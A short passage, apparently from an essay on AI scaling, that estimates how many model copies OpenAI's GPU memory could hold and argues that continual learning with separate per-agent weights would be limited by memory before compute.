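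The easiest work was probably automated first, as with the older estimates from vision and speech programs, so the remaining human abilities could need more memory. But much of the brain controls the body, and a machine that only does cognitive work may not need the equivalent of those synapses. The language tests don't measure control of a body.

These systems provide little evidence about how much memory continual learning would need. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers depends on the workers sharing weights. If OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents each have 80 gigabytes of memory, together they have about 38 petabytes. That is enough for roughly 27,000 separate copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, or 384 brain-scale models. If each agent had to change most of its own weights, a company would run out of memory long before it ran out of computing power.
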